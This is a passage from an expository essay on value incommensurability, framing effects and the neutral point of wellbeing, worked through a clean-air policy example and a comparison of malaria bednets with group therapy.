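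The coffee case is convincing, but a person has an authority over their own tastes that a minister does not have over what is good for the country. Chang therefore offers an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. A sufficiently expensive version of B is worse than A, and cutting its cost one dollar at a time eventually makes it better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse policy into a better one, some version in between must be neither better nor worse than A. That version cannot be equal to A. If it were, a version costing fifty cents more would be worse than A and one costing fifty cents less would be better, so a single dollar would turn a worse policy into a better one.

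Someone who believes in exact weights can still insist that one particular dollar makes the difference, as it always does in a weighted sum. The disagreement is about whether the values themselves are that precise or only the formula is.

### A fourth relation, or a vague one

Chang accepts that A may be neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They may be *on a par*, a fourth relation that holds between options that differ in kind but are similar in value.

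In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo.

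In the same kind of series for the clean-air rules, the number of deaths A avoids falls from 100 to one, one death at a time. The last version is plainly worse than B, which avoids more deaths, costs the budget less and loses fewer jobs. By Chang's principle, each earlier version, including A itself, is comparable with B.

Chang admits that the principle fails if people cannot balance the goods against each other at all. Suppose nobody can compare your wellbeing with mine, and we count one policy as better only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. A policy that gives you 10 and me 9 is incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. But if the second policy gave you 10 instead of 9, it would be better than the first, so a small change would make incomparable policies comparable. The argument for parity will therefore not persuade someone who denies that lives and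 jobs can be balanced.

Chang's series also resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that Chang's series relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way that the paradox relies on the vagueness of "heap".

The philosopher John Broome thinks that vagueness explains the hard cases too. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, he compares "better than" with "redder than". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely not redder than that orange, but some colors between the red and the purple are borderline. One way to handle a vague word is to list the precise meanings it could have and count a sentence as definitely true if it is true on every one of them.

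For the clean-air rules, each precise meaning of "better" could correspond to one value of *v*. If every value from 8 to 20 is acceptable, "B is better than N" is definitely true, while "A is better than B" is true at some values and false at others. On this reading, the comparison between A and B is unsettled because the meaning of "better" has not been fixed, and there is no fourth relation between them.

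Chang objects that vagueness should be easy to remove. If somebody has to put a borderline bald man on one of two lists, they can toss a coin. But a minister who tosses a coin to choose between a *v* of 12 and a *v* of 16 has not found out which rule is better. Chang makes the same point about weights in general. Even with a list of acceptable weightings, people can still argue about which to use, and that argument is about values, not the meaning of a word.

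The two accounts give different advice when choices come in sequence. Suppose the minister picks A over B this year. Next year B costs $210 million, and the minister switches to it. Neither choice looks wrong alone, but the government ends up paying more for a policy it could have had for $200 million.

On Broome's view, one of the two choices was definitely a mistake, even if nobody can say which. Choosing A over B makes sense only if *v* is at least 14.5, and choosing the more expensive B over A makes sense only if *v* is at most about 14.3, so no value supports both choices. Chang replies that hard choices leave room for people to change direction rationally, even at a loss, as when they leave one career for another. That defense suits a person shaping their own life better than a minister who has wasted $10 million of public money, though a newly elected minister with different values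 could make the second choice in good faith.

### Keeping only the verdicts that every weight supports

A government can act without settling this dispute. The economist Amartya Sen developed a method of partial ranking that works whether or not the goods share a scale. The analyst collects all the weights that people regard as admissible and ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher under all of them.

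Suppose the minister's advisers agree that preventing a death is worth between $8 million and $20 million, and that preventing a job loss is worth $100,000.

| Comparison | Difference at *v* = 8 ($ million) | Difference at *v* = 20 ($ million) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus N | +90 | +570 | B is better |
| A minus B | −390 | +330 | unranked |
| A minus N | −300 | +900 | unranked |

The totals are linear in *v*, so checking the two ends of its range is enough. B has a higher total than N throughout, so the minister can rule out doing nothing. A and B stay unranked, and the minister can choose either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen held that a justified choice need only be no worse than any other option. If it had to be at least as good as every other option, the minister would have nothing to choose.

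B still beats N if the advisers also disagree about jobs, as long as none of them values a lost job at $400,000 or more. Rejecting N also doesn't require anyone to decide how likely each value of *v* is, which an analyst who compares options by the share of weights under which each one wins must do.

But the result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If one adviser persuades the others to include values down to $5 million, N returns to the list. If they instead lower the top of the range to $14 million, A drops out and only B remains. People who could not agree on a single weight may find it just as hard to agree on which weights are unreasonable.

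Sen's rule can also keep an option that no weight would select, such as the balanced option that scored (4, 4) against (10, 0) and (0, 10). Neither rival beats it at every weight, because each scores close to zero when the weight on its strong attribute is small, so the partial ranking keeps all three. Someone who reads the case as Broome does should still reject the balanced option, because every admissible weight makes some other option better, but someone who thinks the two goods have no common scale can choose it without regret.

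The philosopher Caspar Hare pointed out that risk creates another complication. Suppose a court is equally likely to rule for or against the government, and the minister must choose a plan before the ruling. Under the first plan, the government gets A if it wins and B if it loses, and saves $10 million either way. Under the second, it gets B if it wins and A if it loses, and saves nothing. Hare would choose the first plan, because both give an even chance of A or B and the first also saves $10 million for certain. He would do so even though the two plans' outcomes are unranked whichever way the court rules. The partial ranking also favors the first plan if the analyst averages over the court's rulings at each value of *v* before comparing the plans, because the first is then $10 million ahead at every value.

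### Priorities, limits and vetoes

Other rules restrict trade-offs more severely. A government that gives *absolute priority* to avoiding deaths compares the options on deaths first, and considers cost and jobs only to break ties. It would therefore choose A, even if A cost $900 billion.

Giving absolute priority to preventing deaths sometimes amounts to giving each death a very large weight, even though it looks like a refusal to use weights. If deaths come in whole numbers and the other harms of every option total at most $1,100 million, any *v* above 1,100 ranks the options exactly as absolute priority does. The equivalence fails when the forecasts include fractions of an expected death, because at any fixed *v* other harms can outweigh a small enough fraction, which they can never do under absolute priority.

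A *threshold* limits the priority to part of the range. Griffin's "discontinuity" is one version, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. A minister might require every rule to avoid at least 30 deaths and eliminate no more than 1,500 jobs. N fails on deaths and A fails on jobs, so only B remains. To this minister, no gain elsewhere can make up for missing either limit. British officials, by contrast, use minimum standards to avoid awkward interactions between attributes.

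A threshold excludes an option that barely exceeds it, however large the option's benefits. Under a limit of 1,500 jobs lost, a rule that eliminated 1,501 jobs and avoided 1,000 deaths would fail, while B, which avoids 40 deaths, would pass. Raising the limit to 2,000 would put A back on the list. A threshold is easiest to defend when something changes at that point, such as when a lake can no longer support fish.

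Bernard Roy denied that there is always a true ranking to discover. In the 1960s he began developing ELECTRE, a family of methods for judging whether there is a good enough case that one option is at least as good as another. If there is, the first option *outranks* the second. In a simple version, the case must pass two tests. *Concordance* requires that the attributes on which the first option does at least as well as the second carry enough of the total weight. The *veto* blocks the claim if the first option does much worse on any single attribute. The weights work like votes rather than trade-off rates.

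Suppose deaths get 40 percent of the votes, cost 35 percent and jobs 25 percent. A claim in favor of an option needs 60 percent to pass, but it fails regardless of the vote if the rival option would avoid over 50 more deaths.

| Claim | Votes in favor | Fewer deaths avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is at least as good as A | 60% | 60 | vetoed |
| N is at least as good as A | 60% | 100 | vetoed |
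| N is at least as good as B | 60% | 40 | passes |
| A is at least as good as B, or as N | 40% | none | too few votes |
| B is at least as good as N | 40% | none | too few votes |

N outranks B, and A is unranked against both, so the shortlist is A and N. This excludes B, which beat N at every *v* from 8 to 20. If the veto were set at 30 deaths instead of 50, no option would outrank any other.

N passes against B because concordance counts which attributes favor an option, regardless of how large the advantage is. N would get the same 60 percent if it saved only one dollar and one job. Later versions of ELECTRE soften these cut-offs by ignoring negligible differences and letting a veto build up gradually. The analyst still has to set each limit, and the shortlist can depend on those choices.

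### The price inside every choice

Supporters of explicit weights reply that nobody can avoid trading one good for another. If each job is valued at $100,000, a minister who chooses B over A has implicitly valued an avoided death at no more than $14.5 million, whether or not the minister writes that number down.

The reply is particularly effective against absolute priority. If avoiding deaths always comes first, a rule expected to avoid 100.1 deaths at a cost of $50 billion beats A. Repeating that choice for each further tiny reduction in risk would eventually leave nothing for schools, courts or pensions. Few people who say that life has no price accept these consequences. The money could also have avoided more deaths elsewhere, so even a government that cared only about deaths would have to consider the cost of avoiding each one.

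The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling have objected that any dollar figure for a life is arbitrary or offensive. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* argues in response that regulators may still need such figures to improve their decisions. It traces one EPA figure, $6.1 million, to wage studies in which workers earned about $61 more a year for an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000.

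Yet a rate calculated from a choice does not justify the choice. An agency that wastes $500 million on a rule that avoids one death has implicitly valued avoiding that death at $500 million or more, but this does not show that the figure is right. The minister may have chosen B to keep a promise to the workers, or because a law forbade A. A single choice also sets only a limit on the rate. B is the better choice at both 6 and 14, so choosing it over A and N does not show which of those values the minister holds.

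Raz's distinction between jobs and cash also applies to the wage figures. The $61 is what workers accepted as part of a job, along with colleagues, a career and a place to live. This does not mean that they would accept $61 from a stranger for the same risk, or that a government may impose the risk on them whenever the benefit to others exceeds $61.

So the implied rate is a reason to examine a choice, and the minister may have a good answer. But the lack of a single correct rate does not make every choice defensible. With a range of $8 million to $20 million, the minister can defend either A or B, but not the rejection of a program that would avoid deaths at $3 million each and has no other drawback.

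## Whether a reversal caused by wording is a mistake

A minister who could defend either A or B might still be uneasy to learn that the choice had depended on how an official worded the briefing. Psychologists use the term *framing effect* for a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Choosing and matching are different tasks, but in a framing effect only the wording changes. Many decision theorists consider it plainly irrational to change a choice for this reason. Others argue that people learned something from the wording, or had no settled preference to begin with.

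### Six hundred lives, described twice

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

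When the sure program was described as saving 200 of 600 people, 72 percent of the first group chose it. Only 22 percent of the second group chose it when it was described as letting 400 die, although both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Both programs save 200 people on average, so a weighted sum that counts every life equally gives a tie, and someone who used it could reasonably pick either program. But the tie doesn't explain why the wording shifted so many people's choices in the same direction.

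The effect has replicated well, though it was smaller in later experiments. In the original data, the odds of choosing the sure program were about nine times as high when the wording mentioned lives saved. The *Many Labs* project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found odds about three times as high. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries and found odds about three and a half times as high, though the size of the effect varied by country. Their volunteers came through social media, and nearly three quarters were women.

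Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to reduce the effect of the wording much. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the sure program in the first wording and 41 percent in the second. About a quarter of them had seen the problem before, and the effect was no smaller for them. Rachev and colleagues, however, found a smaller effect among people who recognized the problem.

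### A curve measured from a baseline

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose under risk. They think people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a baseline, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. The first wording sets the baseline at 600 deaths, so every outcome looks like a gain, while the second sets it at no deaths, so every outcome looks like a loss.

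Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives.

| Wording | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20.0 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The sure program wins in the first row because saving 200 people feels like more than a third of saving 600. It loses in the second because 400 deaths feel like more than two thirds of 600 deaths. (Tversky and Kahneman also think people give high probabilities less than their full weight, which adds to the pull of a sure gain and the dislike of a sure loss.)

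The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, which Kahneman and Tversky call *loss aversion* in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. Most undergraduates in one of their samples refused to bet $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. Loss aversion does not change the result of the calculation above, because doubling both numbers in the second row leaves their order the same. It matters when an option combines gains with losses, as the clean-air rules do.

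### Three baselines, three recommendations

Suppose the government values an avoided death at $10 million and a job at $100,000, as before, but counts every loss double. Its choice now depends on which policy it starts from. If no rule is in force, switching to B gains $400 million in avoided deaths and loses $230 million in cost and jobs. The loss counts as $460 million, so B scores −$60 million and the government keeps N.

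| Baseline | A | B | N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 − 2 × 1,100 = −1,200 | 400 − 2 × 230 = −60 | 0 | N |
| B | 600 − 2 × 870 = −1,140 | 0 | 230 − 2 × 400 = −570 | B |
| A | 0 | 870 − 2 × 600 = −330 | 1,100 − 2 × 1,000 = −900 | A |

The government keeps whichever option it starts from. With plain weighted utility, by contrast, changing the baseline adds the same constant to every total, so B scores highest each time.

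| Baseline | A | B | N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | −100 | +170 | 0 | B |
| B | −270 | 0 | −170 | B |
| A | 0 | +270 | +100 | B |

The baseline can change the recommendation even when losses count for less than twice as much as gains. B wins from every baseline if the factor for losses is below 1.45. Between 1.45 and about 1.74, a government that starts with A keeps it, while one that starts with N moves to B. Above about 1.74, a government keeps whichever option it starts with.

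The result also does not depend on valuing an avoided death at exactly $10 million. With losses doubled, whichever policy is the baseline is recommended at any value between $7.25 million and $11.5 million. The recommendation is the same from all three baselines only below about $2.9 million, where it is N, and above $29 million, where it is A.

Kahneman and Tversky found the same reluctance to switch in a study of two imaginary jobs, one with better pay and the other with a more comfortable workplace temperature. Most people who imagined holding one job didn't want to move to the other, whichever job they started with.

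An adviser who knows that the minister dislikes losses can therefore choose the policy by choosing the baseline. Suppose the last government announced rule A but never put it into force. An adviser who wants A can treat it as the existing plan and describe B as a change that would let 60 more people die every year. An adviser who wants N can start from today's situation and describe both rules as new costs and layoffs. Neither has to hide or falsify any figures. Kahneman and Tversky warn that a physician or a presidential adviser could steer a decision this way, and lobbyists already do something similar. The credit-card industry insisted that shops call any price difference a cash discount instead of a card surcharge, because customers resent a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount.

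One possible defense is to measure every option from an extreme. If the baseline is an imaginary option that is worst on everything, all changes are gains, and B scores 1,270, N 1,100 and A 1,000. If the baseline is best on everything, all changes are losses, and the doubled scores are −1,660, −2,000 and −2,200, so the ranking is the same. In swing weighting, people already start from the worst option. But this defense works only if the sole distortion is that losses count for more. If value also follows a curve, the two baselines can give different rankings. The two wordings of the disease problem use these extremes, everybody dead and nobody dead, as their baselines.

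### The case for calling it an error

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, use *invariance* for the principle that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They note that theorists have questioned most other rules of rational choice but usually assume this one without stating it. Redescribing a policy doesn't change its effects on people. So if a minister prefers A under one description and B under another, at least one of those preferences must be wrong.

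They compare a reversal caused by wording to looking at mountains. If one peak seems taller from the road and another seems taller from the lake, a hiker knows that one impression is false, but not which one. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak in one respect, because a surveyor can measure a mountain's height, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure how good a policy is.

Framing also affects choices that matter a great deal to people. In a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatment, some respondents read the numbers of survivors and others read the equivalent numbers of deaths. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Radiation was favored by 18 percent of those who read the numbers of survivors and 44 percent of those who read the numbers of deaths. Reducing immediate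 deaths from 10 to zero evidently sounds better than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to the wording as patients.

A pair of bets provides more direct evidence of a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 percent of people, and only 3 percent chose the risky gain and the sure loss. The popular combination gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The unpopular one is better whether it wins or loses, with a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750.

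| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The popular combination is $10 worse whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combined bets, all chose the better one. In a version with smaller stakes, which some participants played for real money, 60 percent still chose the worse combination.

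This result doesn't depend on how cautious people ought to be, since nobody wants $10 less. It also suggests how framing could hurt a government, since departments that each play safe with gains and gamble with losses could together produce a budget that is worse than another possible budget whatever happens.

### What a listener can learn from the wording

The argument from invariance depends on the assumption that the wording gives people no new information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can still reveal something. They call descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice.

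*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments showing that people do make such inferences. In one, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one, and poured water from one into the other until both were half full. Participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for a half-full one. In another, people describing a research team to a manager were more likely to mention its successes if the team was strong. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding sensibly to what the speaker seems to think of the team.

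An experiment about basketball tested whether inference alone could produce a framing effect. People valued a player more when they read that he had made 40 percent of his shots than when they read that he had missed 60 percent. Other people guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading the "made" version. A third group read both percentages, along with one of those guesses. They valued the player more if the guess came from somebody who had read "made", although they had never seen the one-sided description. In a follow-up, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment. They already knew what a good shooting record was, so they had less to learn from the wording.

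This account convincingly explains how people judge a single thing, but it works less well for the disease problem, where both programs are described in the same terms. An official who talks about lives saved is not obviously recommending the sure program over the risky one. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that speakers' choice of wording hints at such a recommendation. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* also rejects logical equivalence as the standard for the disease problem, and criticizes prospect theory for ignoring the interaction between speaker and listener.

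The same inference is risky for a minister. "A would save 100 lives a year" may be a sign that the official who wrote the sentence favors A, which is useful to know if the official is competent and candid. But if the official chose the words to get A adopted, a minister who relies on the wording is doing what the official wanted. Like the basketball experts, a minister with the full table of figures has much less need to guess.

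### "At least 200"

A second reply is that people may take the two wordings to describe different outcomes. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, just as "I have $20" usually means at least $20. On this reading, the sure program saves 200 or more people in the first wording. In the second, at least 400 die, so the program saves 200 or fewer. It therefore makes sense to choose the sure program in the first wording and reject it in the second.

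Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. When he asked participants how they understood the number, 64 percent said "at least", 30 percent said "exactly" and 6 percent said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read it as "at least". When the wording gave both parts of the outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the share reading "at least" fell to 24 percent and the framing effect disappeared.

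However, complete sentences make the numbers exact and also mention both survivors and deaths in both versions. The second change could remove the effect even if nobody had misread a number. Adding only the word "exactly" separates these explanations, because it makes the number exact without mentioning the other people.

Mandel found that adding "exactly" roughly halved the effect. With the original wording, 58 percent of his participants chose the sure program when they read about lives saved and 26 percent when they read about deaths. With "exactly", 59 and 43 percent did. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and a drop of that size could have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, also added the word, with about 98 people in each group, and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class,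 had recently seen 63 percent of students choose the sure program in one wording and 25 percent in the other. So Mandel's reading cannot be the whole explanation.

Larger experiments have since tested complete descriptions. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) wrote 18 pairs of program descriptions that mentioned the good outcomes, the bad ones or both, and compared them in 81 ways with 906 people online and 521 students. Which outcomes the descriptions mentioned made a large difference. Mandel would expect this, but prospect theory does not predict it. A considerable framing effect remained after they balanced which outcomes were mentioned. Only 97 of their participants had chosen between completely described programs, so in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay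 (2026) repeated the work with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and found the effect again. Incomplete wording seems to explain part of the original reversal, and the rest occurs even when readers see both numbers.

### When losing something is a real harm

Another reply is that a loss from the baseline can do more damage than a missed gain. A worker who loses a job may also lose a house they bought because they had that job, while someone who never got the job would not have bought the house. In that case "2,000 jobs lost" and "2,000 jobs not created" describe different outcomes, and a minister who treats them differently is not violating invariance.

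Kahneman and Tversky accept that such a reversal is not always a mistake. They asked people to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost either a $10 bill or a $10 ticket. Of those who imagined losing the cash, 88 percent would still buy a ticket, but only 46 percent of those who imagined losing a ticket would buy another. Both losses are $10, but paying twice for the same play may be more annoying, and annoyance is a real consequence. The annoyance may fade when people think it over, though. People who considered the lost cash first were more willing to replace a lost ticket, whereas considering the lost ticket first did not make people less willing to buy one after losing cash.

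If every feeling about a description makes the outcome a different one, nobody can be inconsistent, and this defense could excuse any reversal. The philosopher John Broome suggests counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Losing a home is such a difference, but hearing the word "die" where somebody else heard "saved" is not, because the same people live and die.

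For the clean-air rules, suppose the minister accepts that losing an existing job is twice as bad as failing to gain one, and doubles only the job losses. Starting from N, B scores +140 and A scores −300. From A, B scores +270. From B, both alternatives score below zero. B wins from every starting point, so the extra harm to workers can't justify the three-way reversal.

To get a reversal, the minister would have to count other losses double as well. Somebody might argue that withdrawing protection from people who rely on it is worse than never having provided it, and so give double weight to deaths that result from weakening a rule. With deaths and jobs both counted double, the recommendation is A if A is already in force, and B if the government starts from B or N. This view could be reasonable, but it depends on what people actually rely on. If A has only been announced in a press release,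 few people can have come to rely on it, whatever the adviser calls it.

Wording can itself cause some of the harm or relief. In one study, 80 percent of people preferred a 25 percent chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, but only 35 percent refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. People who think of the $50 as the price of protection may also mind paying it less afterward. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that when framing affects how people experience the result, adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act". A minister could therefore have a good reason to describe the cost of clean air to the public as the price of protection, but that doesn't justify an adviser in secretly choosing the minister's baseline.

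### Holding more than one frame

Invariance also assumes that one option is best or that the options are exactly tied. McKenzie and colleagues deny that rational people must always have such a complete ranking. A person's values may leave two options unranked, just as the advisers' range of $8 million to $20 million per death avoided leaves A and B unranked. If a change in description then changes which option that person chooses, neither choice is worse than the other by their own values.

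The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that reacting to several frames can be part of being rational. He is thinking of people whose values conflict, like the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who must decide whether to leave France to fight the Nazis or stay with his mother. The student can see leaving both as serving his country and as abandoning her. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to take up each view, compare them and ask what each leaves out. By this standard, a minister who sees rule A only as 100 lives saved understands it less well than one who also sees it as 2,000 people out of work.

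This defense suits descriptions that bring out different values. Both wordings of the disease problem describe the outcomes in terms of lives, and Bermúdez doesn't use his theory to explain such cases. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wordings might draw attention to different goals, such as guaranteeing that some people survive or keeping open the chance that everyone does. But a person can think of both goals after reading either version.

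It is also unclear how many people regard their own reversals as mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. Deborah Frisch published two experiments in 1993 that asked people who had reversed on the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69 percent said they should, and in the other 47 percent did.

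McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions and found that 71 percent chose the sure program when it was described as saving lives and 55 percent when it was described as letting people die. About one in five changed their answer with the wording. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who changed their answer rated responding differently at 1.3, and the others rated it at 0.1. Reading arguments for and against consistency hardly changed the ratings. The figures cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension test on the arguments, and people who have just given two different answers have a motive to call that reasonable. Still, the ratings are some evidence against the claim that everyone who is swayed by wording wishes they hadn't been.

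McKenzie and colleagues admit that choices which are harmless separately can do damage together, as with the $240 and $750 bets. They doubt that such carefully balanced pairs come up often outside the laboratory. But a government makes many decisions at once and rarely considers their combined effect, so it might not notice such a pair.

In the clean-air case, incomplete values may excuse a minister who picks A after one briefing and B after another. But a minister who starts from N, values an avoided death at $10 million and counts losses double will keep N. The advisers' uncertainty about the value of a life cannot justify that choice, because B beats N at every value in their range.

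Kahneman and Tversky recommend describing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference changes. The minister could ask for the briefing three times, once from each baseline. If the recommendation switches only between A and B, the minister still has to decide which reasons matter more. If it switches to N, the minister should ask who bears the extra losses, and reject N if the only reason for choosing it is that the briefing started there.

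## When the zero point or the curve of utility decides

In plain weighted utility, changing the baseline moved every clean-air total by the same amount and left B in first place. The totals move equally only when all the options contain the same people for the same length of time. Suppose an analyst rates each person's wellbeing from 0 to 10 every year, adds up the ratings, and then takes 2 points off each one. Policies that change how well people live, but not how long, all lose the same number of points. A policy that also keeps one person alive for another 30 years loses 60 points more than the others and can drop below them in the ranking.

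An analyst therefore needs a meaningful zero to compare longer lives with better ones. The usual choice is the *neutral point*, the level of wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In an example from Plant, McGuire and Dupret, Bob lives one more year at a wellbeing of 6 out of 10. That year is worth 6 units if the neutral point is 0 and 1 unit if it is 5. Alice's wellbeing rises by one point for two years. Her gain is worth 2 units wherever the neutral point lies, because the neutral point cancels out when we subtract her old level from her new one. If we can help only one of them, we should choose Bob when the neutral point is below 4 and Alice when it is above 4.

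### Bednets or group therapy

Plant, McGuire and Dupret work at the Happier Lives Institute, a British group that evaluates charities by how much they improve wellbeing. In 2022 they compared three charities that work in poor countries. The Against Malaria Foundation provides insecticide-treated bednets, which mainly save lives. StrongMinds runs group therapy for people with depression, and GiveDirectly gives people cash. The researchers measured wellbeing in WELLBYs (wellbeing-adjusted life years). One WELLBY is one point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

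By their estimates, bednets prevent one death for every $3,000 spent. The average victim of malaria dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70, with a life satisfaction of 4.95. Preventing the death is therefore worth 50 × (4.95 − neutral point) WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 0, this comes to 247.5 WELLBYs, or 82.5 per $1,000. Preventing families' grief adds 2.4 per $1,000, and the higher earnings of people who avoid malaria add 4. Therapy produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and cash produces 8, regardless of the neutral point.

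| Neutral point | Bednets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | bednets |
| 1 | 72 | therapy |
| 2 | 56 | therapy |
| 3 | 39 | therapy |
| 4 | 22 | therapy |
| 5 | 6 | therapy |

Therapy overtakes bednets once the neutral point reaches about 0.7. If the neutral point is 5, the average life that bednets save counts as very slightly bad, so extending it lowers total utility, and even cash does better than bednets.

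Plant and colleagues reported a range from bednets being 1.3 times better than therapy to therapy being 12 times better. The 1.3 figure depends on a neutral point of 0 and on an estimate from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that recommends bednets, that the effect on earnings is worth 17 WELLBYs. With Plant and colleagues' own estimate of 4, bednets lead by only about 16 percent. The figure of 12 comes from views on which extending a life is worth little or nothing to the person who lives it.

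### How bad it is to die young

The table counts every lost year in full, whatever the victim's age. This follows *deprivationism*, the view that a death is as bad as the rest of the life would have been good, which makes the deaths of the youngest the worst. Deprivationists must also decide when a life starts to count. If it starts at birth, ending a life just before birth counts as no loss, while ending it just after birth counts as a greater loss than at any later age.

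The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *time-relative interest account* avoids the sudden jump. It discounts the loss when the person has few psychological ties to their later self, such as memories, plans and traits of character. A baby has hardly any, so dying is less bad for it than for an older child. How much less depends on when the ties reach full strength. In the version that Plant and colleagues used, saving a 5-year-old who will live another 65 years is worth 65 good years if the ties reach full strength at age 5, 21 if they do at 15, and 12 if they do at 25.

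This account also has the awkward consequence that a pregnant woman would apparently do little wrong by taking a drug that treats her own illness but causes severe birth defects, because the fetus has only a weak interest in its future. A defender can answer that the child will live with the defects and will by then have a full interest in its own health, whereas a fetus that dies never acquires that interest.

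The choice of account matters greatly for bednets because 58 percent of malaria deaths are of children under five. On average, these children die at 1.5 years old and lose 68.5 years, while older victims die at 46 and lose 24. Young children therefore account for about 80 percent of the years bednets save. Discounting those years put therapy ahead in every combination that Plant and colleagues reported, by 1.1 to 12.5 times.

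*Epicureanism* goes furthest, holding that death cannot be bad for those who die. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that nothing can be bad for someone who does not exist. Nobody experiences being dead, and few of us regard the centuries before our birth as a misfortune. On this view, only the effects on grief and earnings count, and therapy beats bednets by about 12 to 1. Deprivationists reply that a loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it. They argue that a person who dies at 20 has a worse life than they would have had by living to 70, even if they never suffer from being dead. Most people seem to agree, at least about their own deaths.

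Donors who can't decide between these views can average the results, weighting each view by how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks Epicureanism and deprivationism with a neutral point of 0 are equally likely should expect about 48 WELLBYs per $1,000 from bednets, less than the 77 from therapy. Bednets do better only if the probability of deprivationism is above 86 percent. Donors can also follow the view they think is most likely, or divide their money in proportion to the probabilities. Two donors with identical beliefs may therefore choose different charities because they use different rules.

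### Looking for the neutral point

Some researchers are inclined to put the neutral point at 0 on the life satisfaction scale. This implies that nobody can have a bad life, not even a person who answers 0 every year. Others appear to treat 5, the middle of the scale, as neutral. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is about 3, so the average Rwandan would then be better off dead, which very few people would accept. A neutral point between 0 and 5 can avoid both results, but it is hard to justify choosing 2 over 3.

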